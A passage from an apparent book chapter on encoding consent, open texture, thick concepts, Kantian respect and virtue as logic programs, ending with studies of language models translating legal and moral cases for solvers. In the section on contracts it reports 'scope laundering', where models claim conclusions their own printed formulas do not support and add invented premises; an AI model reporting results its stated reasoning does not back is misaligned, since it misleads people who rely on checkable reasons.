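Everything so far treats consent as a way to control what others may do. Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, calls this the Gate Opener Model and argues that it leaves something out. He imagines a wife, Mary, who can put up a protective barrier by an act of will whenever her husband, Ted, tries to have sex with her and she doesn't want to. She can also decide whether he would wrong her by touching her. Yet Ted doesn't recognize that he needs her consent. Something is clearly wrong with their marriage, and giving Mary more control would not fix it.

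Healey proposes a Relational Model, in which consent also lets people deal with each other in a valuable way. When Carla borrows a treasured book from her friend Dan, it matters that she wouldn't take it without his consent, and that they both know this. Healey limits the claim mainly to close relationships, and allows that it may fit business dealings less well. One could object that Ted merely has a bad attitude, which is a separate fault from anything to do with consent. But Healey is explaining what consent is for, and a program that uses consent only to make acts permissible doesn't represent that part of its purpose.

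A logic program can encode part of Healey's shared understanding, which requires that Carla let Dan's consent guide her, that both believe she does, and that each believes the other believes it. These beliefs go only two levels deep, so the program can list them. To test whether Dan's consent guides Carla, the program can remove it by an intervention and check whether she still takes the book.

Ted passes this test only because the barrier stops him from touching Mary when we remove her consent. The program must also remove the barrier to show that he would touch her without it. Even then, a man would pass if only fear of the police held him back, so the programmer would have to remove the police too. To know which obstacles to remove, the programmer must first decide which reasons for holding back count as respecting somebody's consent.

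## Cruelty, respect and character

People who doubt that a program can handle morality usually point to notions like respect, cruelty, reasonableness and virtue. Their objection may be that nobody has written the right rules yet, or that the rules need facts the program doesn't have. Further work could solve either problem. A more serious objection is that each case calls for a judgement that no rule can replace, but if so, other formal methods should have the same trouble as logic programs.

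### Reasonable care and good character

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, H. L. A. Hart discusses a rule against vehicles in a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but nothing in the rule settles whether it covers bicycles, aeroplanes and roller skates. Hart calls this feature of language *open texture*. A term with open texture has clear instances but no list of conditions that decides every case in advance.

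Hart gives two reasons why lawmakers cannot get rid of it. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so their own aims are partly undecided. Somebody who bans vehicles has chosen quiet over cars and buses, but she never considered whether quiet matters more than a child's pleasure in an electric toy car. Somebody has to decide that when the toy car turns up, and studying the word "vehicle" won't help.

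Empirical words have an open texture, just as moral and legal words do. The idea comes from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who argued that no empirical concept excludes every possible doubt. Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* recounts his example of gold, which we define by contrast with some other metals but not with everything that might ever turn up. The non-moral facts in a moral program, such as Carl's injury, therefore have an open texture too.

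A program can at least avoid deciding such cases by accident. If it admits to the park whatever it cannot show to be a vehicle, the toy car gets in although nobody chose to admit it. Strong negation allows a third answer:

```
banned(X)    ← in_park(X), vehicle(X).
vehicle(X)   ← car(X).
-vehicle(X)  ← pram(X).
undecided(X) ← in_park(X), not vehicle(X), not -vehicle(X).
```

If the toy car has its own predicate, its case is now undecided, and the program can refer it to a person. Once that person decides, one more rule covers all later toy cars, much as a precedent would.

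This helps only with cases that no rule covers. In his reply to Hart, Lon Fuller imagined a truck in perfect working order that serves as a memorial in the park. Schauer (2008) explains in *Vehicles in the Park* that people would ordinarily call the truck a vehicle, but Fuller thought we could not know whether the rule applied to it without considering the rule's purpose. Fuller objected to the idea that interpreting a rule usually means finding the meaning of its individual words. If the program had a rule that trucks are vehicles, it would ban the memorial without referring it to anybody. A programmer could add an exception for things that never move, but would first have to think of memorials.

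Some legal terms leave much more to the particular case. Hart takes the duty to use reasonable care to avoid injuring others. It has two aims, to prevent substantial harm and to avoid too great a sacrifice of other interests, and these look easy to encode:

```
careless(X) ← could_take(X, P), not takes(X, P),
              averts(P, H), costs(P, C), H > C.
```

Here H is the harm that precaution P would avert, and C is the sacrifice it requires. A driver gives up almost nothing by stopping to look and listen, so one who doesn't bother is careless. If he is taking a man who is bleeding to death to hospital, he gives up much more by stopping, and the rule may excuse him if he doesn't. But somebody has to supply H and C, and Hart argues that we often haven't decided how much of one interest to give up for another until a case forces us to. Until then, the program may lack that decision even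 if it has a good rule and every relevant fact.

According to Hart, killing is different because hardly anything outweighs the reasons against it, and the exceptions, such as self-defence, are few and fairly simple to state. The law can therefore have a rule against killing instead of a vague standard such as "due respect for human life". This may be one reason why programmers have made so much progress with trolley cases.

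### The British Nationality Act

In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986), Sergot, Sadri and colleagues had to deal with open texture in a real statute. In the summer of 1983 Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the act's 73 pages into rules without expert legal help. The team estimated that the complete act would take about 500 rules. A part with about 150 rules ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory.

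Most of the British Nationality Act depends on things like where and when people were born and who their parents are. It also refers to good character, reasonable excuse and sufficient knowledge of English without defining them. Sergot and colleagues chose the simplest treatment, which is to assume that the vague condition holds and include that assumption in the answer. The program then concludes that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. This is a form of abduction, in which Peter's good character is the assumption. Sergot and colleagues also considered rules of thumb drawn from past cases, but these would not cover every case, and the program leaves them out.

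A program can also ask the user whether a vague concept applies. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, notes that the program then never has to represent the concept. Similarly, one clause of the British Nationality Act lets the Secretary of State replace a limit of twelve months with six years if he "thinks fit". Sergot and colleagues wrote one rule for the ordinary case and another with the extra condition that the Secretary of State has made that decision. The program can treat his decision as a fact, without a theory of what he ought to think fit. This works in law because somebody has the authority to decide, but moral questions usually have no such official.

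Another difficulty turned out to be much less deep. Under the act, a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom is a citizen "unless the contrary is shown", that is, unless somebody shows that the baby was born abroad or that neither parent was a citizen or settled in the country. In modern notation, this takes one rule:

```
citizen(X) ← abandoned_newborn(X), found_in_uk(X),
             not -born_in_uk(X), not -qualifying_parent(X).
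```

Sergot and colleagues had only default negation. If they had written "no parent qualifies" as "the program cannot find a parent who qualifies", the condition would have been true of any baby whose parents were unknown, and the program would have refused citizenship to the children the clause protects. They avoided this by asking the user for the negative facts.

The problem affected a particular kind of logic program, and strong negation, a notation added since, removes it. Better notation cannot define "good character", because the act leaves the standard to whoever applies it. A different formal method would face the same gap, as does a lawyer reading the act in English.

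### What makes an act cruel

The phrase "good character" both describes and praises a person. Words such as "cruel", "rude" and "courageous" also describe and evaluate, and philosophers, following Bernard Williams, call them *thick* concepts. *Thin* concepts such as "good" and "wrong" carry little or no description. The question for logic programming is whether a programmer can write the descriptive part of a thick concept as a rule and add the evaluation separately.

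Philippa Foot thought that the description could be enough. If an act causes offence by showing a lack of respect, she argued, nobody can consistently deny that it is rude, and to call it rude is to condemn it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* discusses this argument, and an earlier version of the entry gives a common reply, which uses the word "lewd". By the same reasoning, anyone who accepts that something is an overt sexual display would have to condemn it. A program makes the reply easy to state:

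```
lewd(A) ← overt_sexual_display(A).
bad(A)  ← lewd(A).
```

Someone who rejects the sexual morality behind the word "lewd" can delete the bottom line and keep the top one. If the top line correctly picks out what people call lewd, the evaluation then looks separate.

It is difficult to find a suitable top line for cruelty. A rule that covers only people who enjoy the suffering they cause would miss a prison guard who leaves a prisoner without water because he can't be bothered to fetch any. If the programmer adds indifference, the rule also covers a surgeon who no longer notices her patients' pain, although she may not be cruel at all. Requiring that the suffering be needless would exclude her, but suffering is needless when nothing worthwhile requires it, and "worthwhile" is an evaluation.

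John McDowell gave an argument in 1981 that would explain why such repairs never end. Applied to cruelty, and with an assumption that the encyclopedia draws out, it runs:

1. If "cruel" separates into a description and an evaluation, some non-evaluative description fits exactly the cruel acts. Somebody could then learn to pick out cruel acts by that description, without understanding why anyone objects to them.
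2. Nobody could learn to do this.
3. So "cruel" does not separate into a description and an evaluation.

A program that derives cruelty from non-moral facts alone is in the position of the learner in premise 1. To support premise 2, McDowell imagines an outsider who observes how a community uses a moral word without trying to understand what its members care about. He doubts that she could always predict how they would apply the word to new cases. On his view, she would have to make sense of their values but not share them. People sometimes attribute the stronger requirement to him, but Blomberg (2007) points out in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument* that he explicitly denies it.

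R. M. Hare replied that a person who doesn't care about kindness could still predict what others will call kind by comparing new cases with old ones. Blomberg objects that Hare assumes the old cases have something non-evaluative in common, which is the point in dispute. Blomberg also thinks McDowell's argument is weak, because premise 2 rests on an intuition about the outsider that others need not share.

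Simon Blackburn accepts that some words, such as "funny", have no unifying description, but he thinks "cruel" and "courageous" do. He also denies that moral judgements need such a description to be consistent. He thinks it is enough that we worry when we react differently to two cases and can find no difference between them. This may answer McDowell, who was attacking the theory that moral judgements express attitudes. It is less help to a programmer, who needs a description to write down.

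There may also be a pattern that nobody has found. People used the word "water" correctly long before anyone knew that water is H2O, and according to the encyclopedia, an evaluative word could similarly match a natural property that is not part of its meaning. In that case, the program would only be missing a rule. Debbie Roberts, who is on the other side of the debate, sets out in *Shapelessness and the Thick* (2011) to clarify the view that thick concepts are irreducibly thick.

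The most useful reply for programmers comes from Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka, whose analysis the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. They accept premise 2 but reject premise 1. On their view, "courageous" separates into parts, but one of the descriptive parts has a further evaluation inside it. An act is courageous if it is good because the agent accepts harm, or a risk of it, for the sake of goods greater than the evil of that harm. Roughly:

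```
courageous(X, A) ← does(X, A), risk_to(X, A, R),
                   aim(X, A, G), value(G, V), V > R.
```

A firefighter who enters a burning house to save a child is courageous, and one who goes in for a hat is not. An outsider who doesn't know what the community values cannot apply the rule, but a program with a list of values can. The same pattern gives a better rule for cruelty:

```
cruel(X, A) ← does(X, A), causes(A, suffering(P)),
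              unmoved(X, suffering(P)), not worth_it(A).
```

This covers the guard and excludes the surgeon. The program can derive "worth_it" from the values it already uses to compare outcomes, and no line labels any particular act as cruel.

These rules still don't handle some cases well. Many people would call a bank robber brave for risking his life, although they don't think the money is worth it. Whether a father is cruel to throw his frightened son into a lake to teach him to swim depends on how much toughness is worth, and people have disagreed about that. The program gives the answer that follows from one set of values. If McDowell is right, no rule can derive cruelty without a set of values, in a logic program or any other system of explicit definitions. Blomberg mentions Jonathan Dancy's suggestion that a neural network might master a concept with no unifying description. If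 that is possible, language models might be able to use these words without a definition.

The evaluation is easier to encode. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts*, many philosophers think a thick word can be negative in one context and positive in another. Shouting at a stranger to get out of a burning building may be rude, but nobody should blame you for it. Defeasible rules can handle this, as they did with other reasons that count for an act in one case and against it in another.

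### Respect for persons

Kant's second formulation of the categorical imperative requires us never to treat people merely as means, but always also as ends. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) defines "means" and "ends" causally. Its model includes the available actions, their consequences and the causal links between them. It also includes the goals of each action, and which actions and consequences affect which people for better or worse.

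A person is treated as a *means* if something the action brings about affects her, for better or worse, and leads to one of the action's goals. She is treated as an *end* if at least one goal affects her positively and none affects her negatively. An action is permitted if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end. Lindner and Bentzen wrote this in Python, but it takes only four rules in a logic program:

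```
means(P)   ← affects(V, P, _), leads_to(act, V),
             leads_to(V, G), goal(G).
end(P)     ← goal(G), affects(G, P, good), not hurt(P).
hurt(P)    ← goal(G), affects(G, P, bad).
forbidden  ← means(P), not end(P).
```

("Leads to" is the but-for test, so the definition inherits its trouble with preemption.)

Their most interesting case involves flowers. Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy to see Alice so pleased. His only goal is Celia's happiness:

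```
goal(celia_happy).
affects(alice_happy, alice, good).
affects(celia_happy, celia, good).
```

The flowers make Alice happy, and her happiness makes Celia happy, so Alice is a means. No goal affects her, so she is not an end, and the program forbids the gift. If the programmer adds "goal(alice_happy)", the program permits it. Nobody is worse off in either version, so utilitarianism and double effect would allow both. Unlike the earlier programs, this one can represent Bob wronging Alice without harming her.

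It is also very demanding. Lindner and Bentzen point out that it requires a passenger to have the taxi driver's earnings among his goals. They also offer a broader reading, in which anyone affected by a direct consequence of the action counts as a means. The man on the side track in Bystander would then be a means too, so Hank would not be allowed to throw the switch.

In other cases the program is too lenient. Suppose a surgeon secretly removes a patient's kidney to save somebody else. The program forbids this because the patient is a means and not an end. If the surgeon also aims to please him with a box of chocolates, one goal benefits the patient and none harms him, so he is an end as well, and the program permits the removal. The definition doesn't measure the size of a benefit. Lindner and Bentzen rely on the same pattern for a man who has his leg amputated to survive, but there the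 verdict is right because the benefit to him is his life.

The lack of any measure also affects their rule about helping. Under the basic definition, Bob may walk past Alice while she drowns, since he isn't using her for anything. They therefore add that, among permitted actions, one should choose an action whose goals benefit the most people. This requires Bob to save Alice rather than walk past, but because the rule counts how many people benefit and not how much, it would require him to hand out sweets to five children instead if he could.

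The worst omission is consent. Kant's own example is a man who borrows money on a false promise to repay it. In the causal model, this is wrong because the borrower's goal, keeping the money, is bad for the lender. Replacing "borrow" with "steal" would change nothing, because no part of the model represents the lie. *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* (2023) instead explains the wrong by the deception, which forces the lender into a situation she has not agreed to. A programmer could add this with the permissions from the program for consent:

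```
merely_used(P) ← means(P), not agreed(P).
```

The taxi driver has agreed to drive for the fare, so the passenger doesn't need to think about the driver's earnings. The patient has not agreed to give up a kidney, and giving the patient chocolates makes no difference. Both cases lacked rules about consent, which other parts of a moral program can supply.

Consent doesn't cover everything Kant meant by dignity, though. He thought that something with dignity, unlike something with a price, cannot be exchanged for an equivalent. He also thought we owe respect to ourselves, so a person's agreement cannot always make it acceptable to use him. One of his examples is a man who enjoys life and lets his talents go to waste, which harms nobody and which the man himself doesn't object to. Lindner and Bentzen admit that they could not find a way to represent what Kant thought was wrong with this.

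Someone also has to decide what affects a person for better or worse. In another of Kant's examples, a man in great pain considers suicide. Lindner and Bentzen write his goal as being dead, which they say cannot benefit him because he will no longer exist, and the program forbids the suicide. If a programmer wrote the goal as the end of his pain and marked this as good for him, the program would permit it. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) criticizes their approach for relying on an "informal and subjective notion of affect". It instead formalizes Kant's first formulation, which asks whether everyone could act on the same principle, and uses defeasible causal laws to look for contradictions. This avoids a list of what is good for whom, but a programmer who wants to represent respect as care for other people's ends needs such a list in any formal system, and judging what belongs on it is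 a large part of respecting someone.

### Virtue and feeling

Virtue ethics starts from the person rather than the act, and holds that the best thing to do is what a virtuous person would do. Feelings matter too, since we think less of somebody who helps while secretly hoping that things get worse. Hurka has a theory of this that looks almost like a program already. Loving what is good and hating what is bad are virtues, and the reverse attitudes are vices. Virtues are themselves good and vices bad, so the definition applies again to attitudes about attitudes:

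```
good(loves(X, S)) ← attitude(loves(X, S)), good(S).
good(hates(X, S)) ← attitude(hates(X, S)), bad(S).
bad(loves(X, S))  ← attitude(loves(X, S)), bad(S).
bad(hates(X, S))  ← attitude(hates(X, S)), good(S).
```

If the death of the man on the loop is bad, the program derives that Walter's delight in it is a vice and Vera's horror a virtue. If a friend admires Walter's delight, that is a vice too. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018) say in *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* that it isn't clear how to automate Hurka's theory, but these four lines seem to do it, because they consider only attitudes that somebody has listed. However, they don't represent degrees of feeling, so a man who loves his stamp collection more than his daughter has two virtues and no vice. The program also needs to be told what people feel, which is a problem of missing facts.

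Govindarajulu and colleagues formalize a different theory, by Linda Zagzebski. She thinks we learn words like "honest" much as we learn "water", by pointing at examples rather than by learning a definition. The examples are people we admire. Using the modal logic that had earlier served for double effect, they define the process in steps:

- *Admiration.* A learner admires what somebody else did if she is pleased and believes that the act had positive utility.
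- *Exemplar.* A person is an exemplar for the learner once the learner has admired him at least n times.
- *Trait.* A person has a trait if he performs the same type of action in at least m situations of the same general type.
- *Learning.* If the learner believes that an exemplar has a trait, she acts the same way in situations of that type.

A person is virtuous if at least n others regard him as an exemplar, and a virtue is a trait that at least n virtuous people have. (The formula for virtue omits the word "virtuous", so as written any habit that n people share is a virtue. One extra condition would fix this.)

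A small simulation tested the definitions. A seller has a new item and an old one, and describes both accurately when asked. An observer who already regards the seller as an exemplar generalizes from what she sees by replacing what differs between the examples with a variable, so honesty with Jack and honesty with Jill become honesty with everyone. When somebody asks her about another item, she describes it accurately too, and the prover takes 3.6 seconds to derive this. Inductive logic programming uses similar methods, so only the nested beliefs seem beyond a logic program.

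The observer learned a habit of stating what she believes to be true if stating it has positive utility, which is not quite honesty. If admitting a defect would do more harm than good according to the program's utilities, the habit doesn't require her to mention it.

Learning from examples also leaves open which details to copy. Hart describes a father who takes off his hat in church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The boy has to work out whether it matters which hand his father used, or that he put the hat under the seat. He can do this because he has some idea of what adults consider important. A program that generalizes from examples has no such guide, so if the father always used his right hand and the program has a predicate for hands, it makes using the right hand part of the trait.

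The definition of admiration raises a deeper difficulty, because it requires a learner to have a measure of goodness before she has anyone to learn it from. For Zagzebski, we find good people through admiration and then learn from them what goodness is. In the formal version, the learner can admire an act only if she already believes it has positive utility. Govindarajulu and colleagues leave the source of the utilities to later work, but the utilities fill the role that Zagzebski's theory gives to exemplars. Without the utilities, admiration would only be pleasure at what somebody did, and a swindler who pleased n people would count as virtuous.

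Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar (2025) say that virtues are hard to break into discrete items, so *ApplE*, their formal catalogue of ethical concepts, uses an agent's moral intention as an indication of virtue instead. But one well-intended gift doesn't show that someone is generous, since a miser can also give generously once with the best of intentions.

Many virtue ethicists would say that all these attempts fail for the same reason. McDowell argued in "Virtue and Reason" (1979) that nobody can codify what virtue requires. However carefully someone wrote the rules, applying them mechanically would sometimes be wrong, and a virtuous person would see this. The claim must be about new cases, since a long enough list of rules can reproduce any set of past judgements. It must also be about rules that people could actually write down. If two cases can differ morally only when they also differ in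 some non-moral way, as Blackburn assumes, then every complete description of a case has a correct verdict in principle, but listing all the verdicts might take for ever.

If McDowell is right, no finite set of rules can replace the judgement needed here, so a modal logic or a causal model would do no better than a logic program. The failures so far don't prove him right, because most of these programs are small and their faults have ordinary explanations. His claim is also more plausible for some virtues than for others. If Hart is right that very little outweighs the wrong of killing, a few rules may cover most of what a decent person would do about killing. Rules seem to cover very little of tact, since what is tactful with one friend may hurt another.

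Julia Annas compares learning virtue to learning the piano. Beginners do as they are told, while experts act on understanding gained from experience and reflection. The observer in the simulation is a beginner who has copied one habit from one teacher. Suppose a child asks this observer whether his mother, who is in hospital, will die. The rule about honesty applies, but she cannot learn from it how much to tell him or whether to sit down first.

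## Turning a described case into facts

To advise anyone on what to tell the child whose mother is in hospital, a program would need facts about how ill she is, how old he is and what he already knows. So far, every program's author has supplied such facts. To get these facts from an ordinary description, somebody has to choose the details that matter, name them in the program's vocabulary, and add what the description leaves unsaid.

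*Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* includes an easy example. John is carrying a football. He walks to the kitchen, picks up an apple, walks to the park, picks up a baseball and drops the football. The question is what he is carrying at the end. The programmer doesn't have to record where John went, because it doesn't affect the answer. Naming is also simple, because the instructions to the language model that translates such stories list the permitted predicates, so "moved to the bathroom" and "went to the hallway" both become "go_to". The story doesn't state that John keeps hold of the apple on his way to the park, but the program can infer it from the event calculus rule that conditions persist.

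Here the question determines what is relevant, and nobody disputes what "carrying" means. In a moral case, people may disagree about what is relevant and what the terms mean.

### Ana's ladder

In May, Ben borrows Ana's ladder and tells her she can have it back whenever she likes. In August she comes for it and finds nobody in. She opens the side gate, takes the ladder from Ben's shed and goes home. Ben was halfway through painting his gutters.

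Did Ana wrong Ben? The consent program has a general rule for this: one person wrongs another by doing, without permission, something that the other has a claim against. One programmer might write these facts, with months as numbers:

```
claim(ben, ana, enter_shed).
does(ana, enter_shed, fetch_ladder, 8).
consents(ben, ana, enter_shed, fetch_ladder, 5).
```

This programmer takes Ben's remark as leave to come and get the ladder. The permission starts after May and nothing ends it, so Ana does not wrong Ben. A second programmer keeps the top two lines and replaces the last one:

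```
promised(ben, ana, hand_over_ladder).
```

On this reading, Ben promised to hand the ladder over when Ana asked for it. The program contains no permission for Ana to enter the shed, so it derives that she wronged Ben. "You can have it back whenever you like" supports either reading.

A third programmer might record only that Ana took the ladder, which is hers. This programmer treats the gate and the shed as irrelevant, like John's walk to the kitchen, so the program derives no wrong. None of the three programmers mentions the gutters, though a rule about harm might need them. The story also omits whether the gate was locked and whether Ana and Ben often walk into each other's gardens. People who hear the story probably fill in such details without noticing, and in different ways.

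The rules are the same each time and the engine applies them correctly, so checking its reasoning would not show which version is best. The second programmer could record only Ben's words and add a rule for what such words count as, but then she or he would be making the same choice in a rule instead of a fact.

### Language models as translators

A language model can now translate a description of a case into facts and rules. A solver, such as a Prolog engine or a theorem prover, then usually draws the conclusion. *DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 6,232 tasks about United States federal tax, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. The tasks concern law and company policy rather than morality, but they have official answers, which makes mistakes easier to find.

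For each task, the model receives the rules, a case and a question. It either answers directly or writes a Prolog program, with or without worked examples. Dou and colleagues tested eight general models and three built for coding. They report scores on hard subsets of 28 to 80 cases, which they picked from cases that at least one of three strong models had failed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models on the two kinds of task whose answer is a sum of money.

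| Model | Tax, direct | Tax, Prolog | Tax, Prolog with examples | Baggage, direct | Baggage, Prolog | Baggage, Prolog with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 33.5 | 44.4 | 15.2 | 37.8 | 18.5 | 90.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9 | 44.0 | 33.1 | 28.4 | 40.2 | 52.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.7 | 27.6 | 17.1 | 29.9 | 2.5 | 77.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.2 | 21.9 | 21.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.1 | 8.7 | 0.7 | 12.8 | 4.6 | 22.9 |

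Writing a program nearly tripled GPT-5.1's score on the tax cases but roughly halved Claude's. Worked examples helped every model on the baggage cases but none of these five on the tax cases. With only 35 hard tax cases, the margins of error are often around 15 points either way, so the smaller differences mean little. Results on the yes-or-no questions were just as mixed. Writing a program improved GPT-5.1's performance on housing law but worsened it on immigration appeals.

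Dou and colleagues also classified the errors in cases that o3, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 failed every time. For tax calculations without worked examples, 52% of the errors were wrong facts, such as a person's filing status, and 35% were wrong rules. In housing law, over 90% were wrong rules. A solver cannot catch either kind of error, because it takes the facts and rules as given.

Even a correct program may have to add a fact that the case description leaves out. In one tax case, Harold dies in February 2016, and the question is what his widow Alice owes for 2017. The description doesn't specify whether she remarried. The reference program, which Dou and colleagues supply as a model answer, includes the fact that she did not. Most readers would make the same assumption, and Alice's tax rate as a surviving spouse depends on it.

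The reference program for an immigration appeal adds much more. A man who had posted a bond for a foreign national failed to produce that person when the authorities asked. He argued that the official notice was invalid because it gave no time or place for the hearing. The main legal question is whether this excuses him. The program settles this with a rule that the defect is no defence if the notice lacked a time or place and he relied on that fact, so the argument fails whenever he makes it. The program gives the official answer, that the appeal fails, but someone wrote the decisive judgement into it as a rule.

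Programs like this can pass because Dou and colleagues accepted a program if it ran without errors and gave the official answer, and had people check only a sample. Matching the accepted answer is too weak a standard here, as it was for the one-line program that forbids pushing the man off the footbridge.

Later tests in *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) included some newer models and dropped Prolog. The models searched a file containing the statute with ordinary commands and did calculations in Python. With one set of tools, GPT-5.2's score on the hard tax sums rose from 30% to 60%, and Qwen3.5-397B's from 53% to 77%. But the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B fell from 34% to 11%, and Qwen3.5-397B got none of the baggage fees right. Some of these failures were timeouts, since a quarter of the open models' attempts with these tools ran past a ten-minute limit and counted as wrong.

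The scores for direct answers also differ between the two papers. GPT-5.1 gets 16% on tax in one and 54% in the other, so comparing results only within a paper is safer. The best models of December 2026 are newer than all of these and would probably do better. But a high score in the later runs shows that a model can apply a statute, not that it can write one as a program, and no solver checks the reasoning.

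### What a contract leaves out

In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) directly studied what a text leaves unsaid, again in law. They relabelled 400 pairs from a collection that matches clauses in real confidentiality agreements with statements each clause might support, contradict or leave open. Under their strict test, a statement follows from a clause only if it must be true whenever the clause is true. Of the statements that earlier annotators had marked as following, 71 failed this test.

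For example, one clause lets the recipient use information solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed. Strictly, this forbids use for purposes not stated in the agreement only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, a condition that is easy to overlook. Even with written guidelines, the two annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels, and most of their disagreements were about whether a statement followed or was left open.

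Wang and colleagues then compared several ways of using five language models. In the simplest, the model labels the pair directly. In another, it translates the pair into logic and reports what a solver would conclude. In a third, the solver Z3 actually runs on the translation. The table gives the percentage of correct labels. Always choosing the most common label would be correct 48% of the time.

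| Model | Direct label | Model reports the solver's result | Solver runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 45.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 65.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 69.1 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 58.6 | 42.1 |

Every model scored higher when it reported the solver's result than when the solver ran. Bad code explains part of the difference. After three rounds of repairs, 29% of Llama's programs and 24% of DeepSeek's were still unusable. But Claude also scored 8.5 points lower when the solver ran, even though all of its programs were usable.

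The rest of the explanation seems to be that the models weren't working from their own translations. Often a model reported that a statement followed or was contradicted when the solver, given the same translation, could establish neither. Wang and colleagues call this *scope laundering* and found it in 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS and 52.5% for Qwen (28.6% without the invalid programs). Someone who only wants the right label may prefer the model's guess, but the formulas printed beside that guess may not support it, so anyone who wants a reason that can be checked should run the solver.

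Running the solver doesn't remove invented premises, however, and a proof that relies on them can still be valid. One clause of an agreement required either party to return materials on request, but the translation added permissions and a clause about which duties survive the agreement, none of which was in the text.

### Moral cases

There is less evidence about moral cases. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino wrote 103 short cases for *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026), 47 of them in bioethics. Each case has premises, a conclusion and an explanation of why the conclusion follows. A language model translates all three into logic, and the theorem prover Isabelle searches for a proof. If Isabelle finds none, the model revises the explanation to fill the gap, up to three times.

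They tried four logics, none of which is a logic program. In first-order logic, the model has to add any principle about duties as a premise. KD, the standard deontic logic described earlier, has some of these principles built in. The other two have an operator for conditional duties, and one of them is the logic of Carmo and Jones in which Kjos-Hanssen found a flaw. The table gives the percentage of bioethics cases that ended in a proof.

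| Logic | GPT-4o | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | 12.8 | 14.9 |
| KD | 76.6 | 68.1 |
| Conditional logic that ranks worlds | 38.3 | 53.2 |
| Carmo and Jones | 83.0 | 66.0 |

In the ten cases that needed only common sense, first-order logic did at least as well as any other logic, scoring 80% and 90% with the two models. So the choice of logic clearly matters, at least for these models, which were already old in 2026.

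The value of a proof is less clear. In one case, a patient severely confused by a high fever refuses a simple treatment that would save his life. The premises are that one should respect autonomy and that promoting wellbeing is good, and the conclusion is that you ought to treat him. Only the logic of Carmo and Jones led to a proof. In the process, GPT-4o added the premise that when a refusal is not autonomous, the duty to provide life-saving treatment "takes precedence", which is nearly the conclusion itself.

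Someone who started from the opposite conclusion could probably get a proof too, by letting the model add the premise that a refusal counts however confused the patient is. The system checks that the premises don't contradict each other, but not that they are true. Farjami and colleagues say they make no claim about how anyone should judge the cases. Their percentages therefore measure how often a model can find premises that lead to a given verdict. Finding such premises helps make an argument explicit, but it is no evidence that the verdict is right.

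A default rule would suit this patient better than any of the four logics, because his confusion works as an exception:

```
reason_not_to_treat ← refuses, not confused.
```

The model, or the programmer, would still have to decide how confused a person must be.

A check on moral dilemmas from novels has a similar limit. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, had a language model extract dilemmas from four classic works and write each one as a situation and two duties. The solver Z3 then checked that the agent could fulfil either duty in that situation but not both, and 156 of 185 candidates passed. This check tests only the formulas that the model wrote, not whether they match the novels.

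In *Les Misérables*, Jean Valjean has to decide whether to give himself up when a court is about to convict another man in his place. If the model writes his duties as "confess" and "not confess", they conflict by definition. The solver cannot check whether Valjean could have saved the man another way, because the formulas do not include that possibility.

### Separate facts and whole cases

Writing a case as a list of facts assumes that one can judge it from its parts. Many of the programs described earlier give each part a weight and add up the weights. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models judge people in this way. The study used no solver. Ten models repeatedly chose which of two people was morally better, first with each person described by one act and then by two. The choices, which covered 229 acts and 160 two-act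 descriptions, were converted into ratings like those of chess players.

The sum of the ratings of a person's two acts explained 73% of the variation in how the models rated the person. But all ten models rated someone with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong, such as rescuing a stranger from a fire and punching a friend, higher than someone with two minor virtues, although the sums were nearly equal. The average difference was 35 points. When 25 people judged five such pairs, only 62% of their choices agreed with the models', so people may not share this pattern.

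Some of the unexplained variation is presumably noise, but not all of it, because different models tended to depart from the sum in the same places. A programmer who had a model score each fact separately and then added the scores would sometimes get a different verdict from the one the same model gives on the whole case. A programmer who noticed this particular pattern could correct it with an extra rule for extreme acts. However, the result is about judging people by two acts and may not hold for deciding what to do in a dilemma.

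### Asking a person

If neither the model nor the solver can be trusted with the facts and rules, a person can check them. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) presents a prototype for this, built for robots and other machines whose actions a planning program chooses. The user describes the problem and names some principles, such as beneficence or privacy, and a language model proposes specific ethical rules, with reasons. For a self-driving car, a rule might allow an unauthorised shortcut when a passenger urgently needs a doctor, but not on a leisure trip.

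The user can change, delete or add rules, and gives each ethical feature in them a weight from 1 to 5. The model turns the rules into code, which the user also checks. The planner then produces one plan with the rules and one without, and the system displays them side by side.

The comparison seems the most useful part, since someone who cannot judge a line of code may still see that a plan is wrong. But it covers only the current problem, and a bad rule may not cause an error until a later one. In an earlier test of the method, the model produced working code 82.2% of the time. Zhong and colleagues don't report testing whether users catch the mistakes, and they acknowledge that most of the intended users won't know the planning language they have to check.

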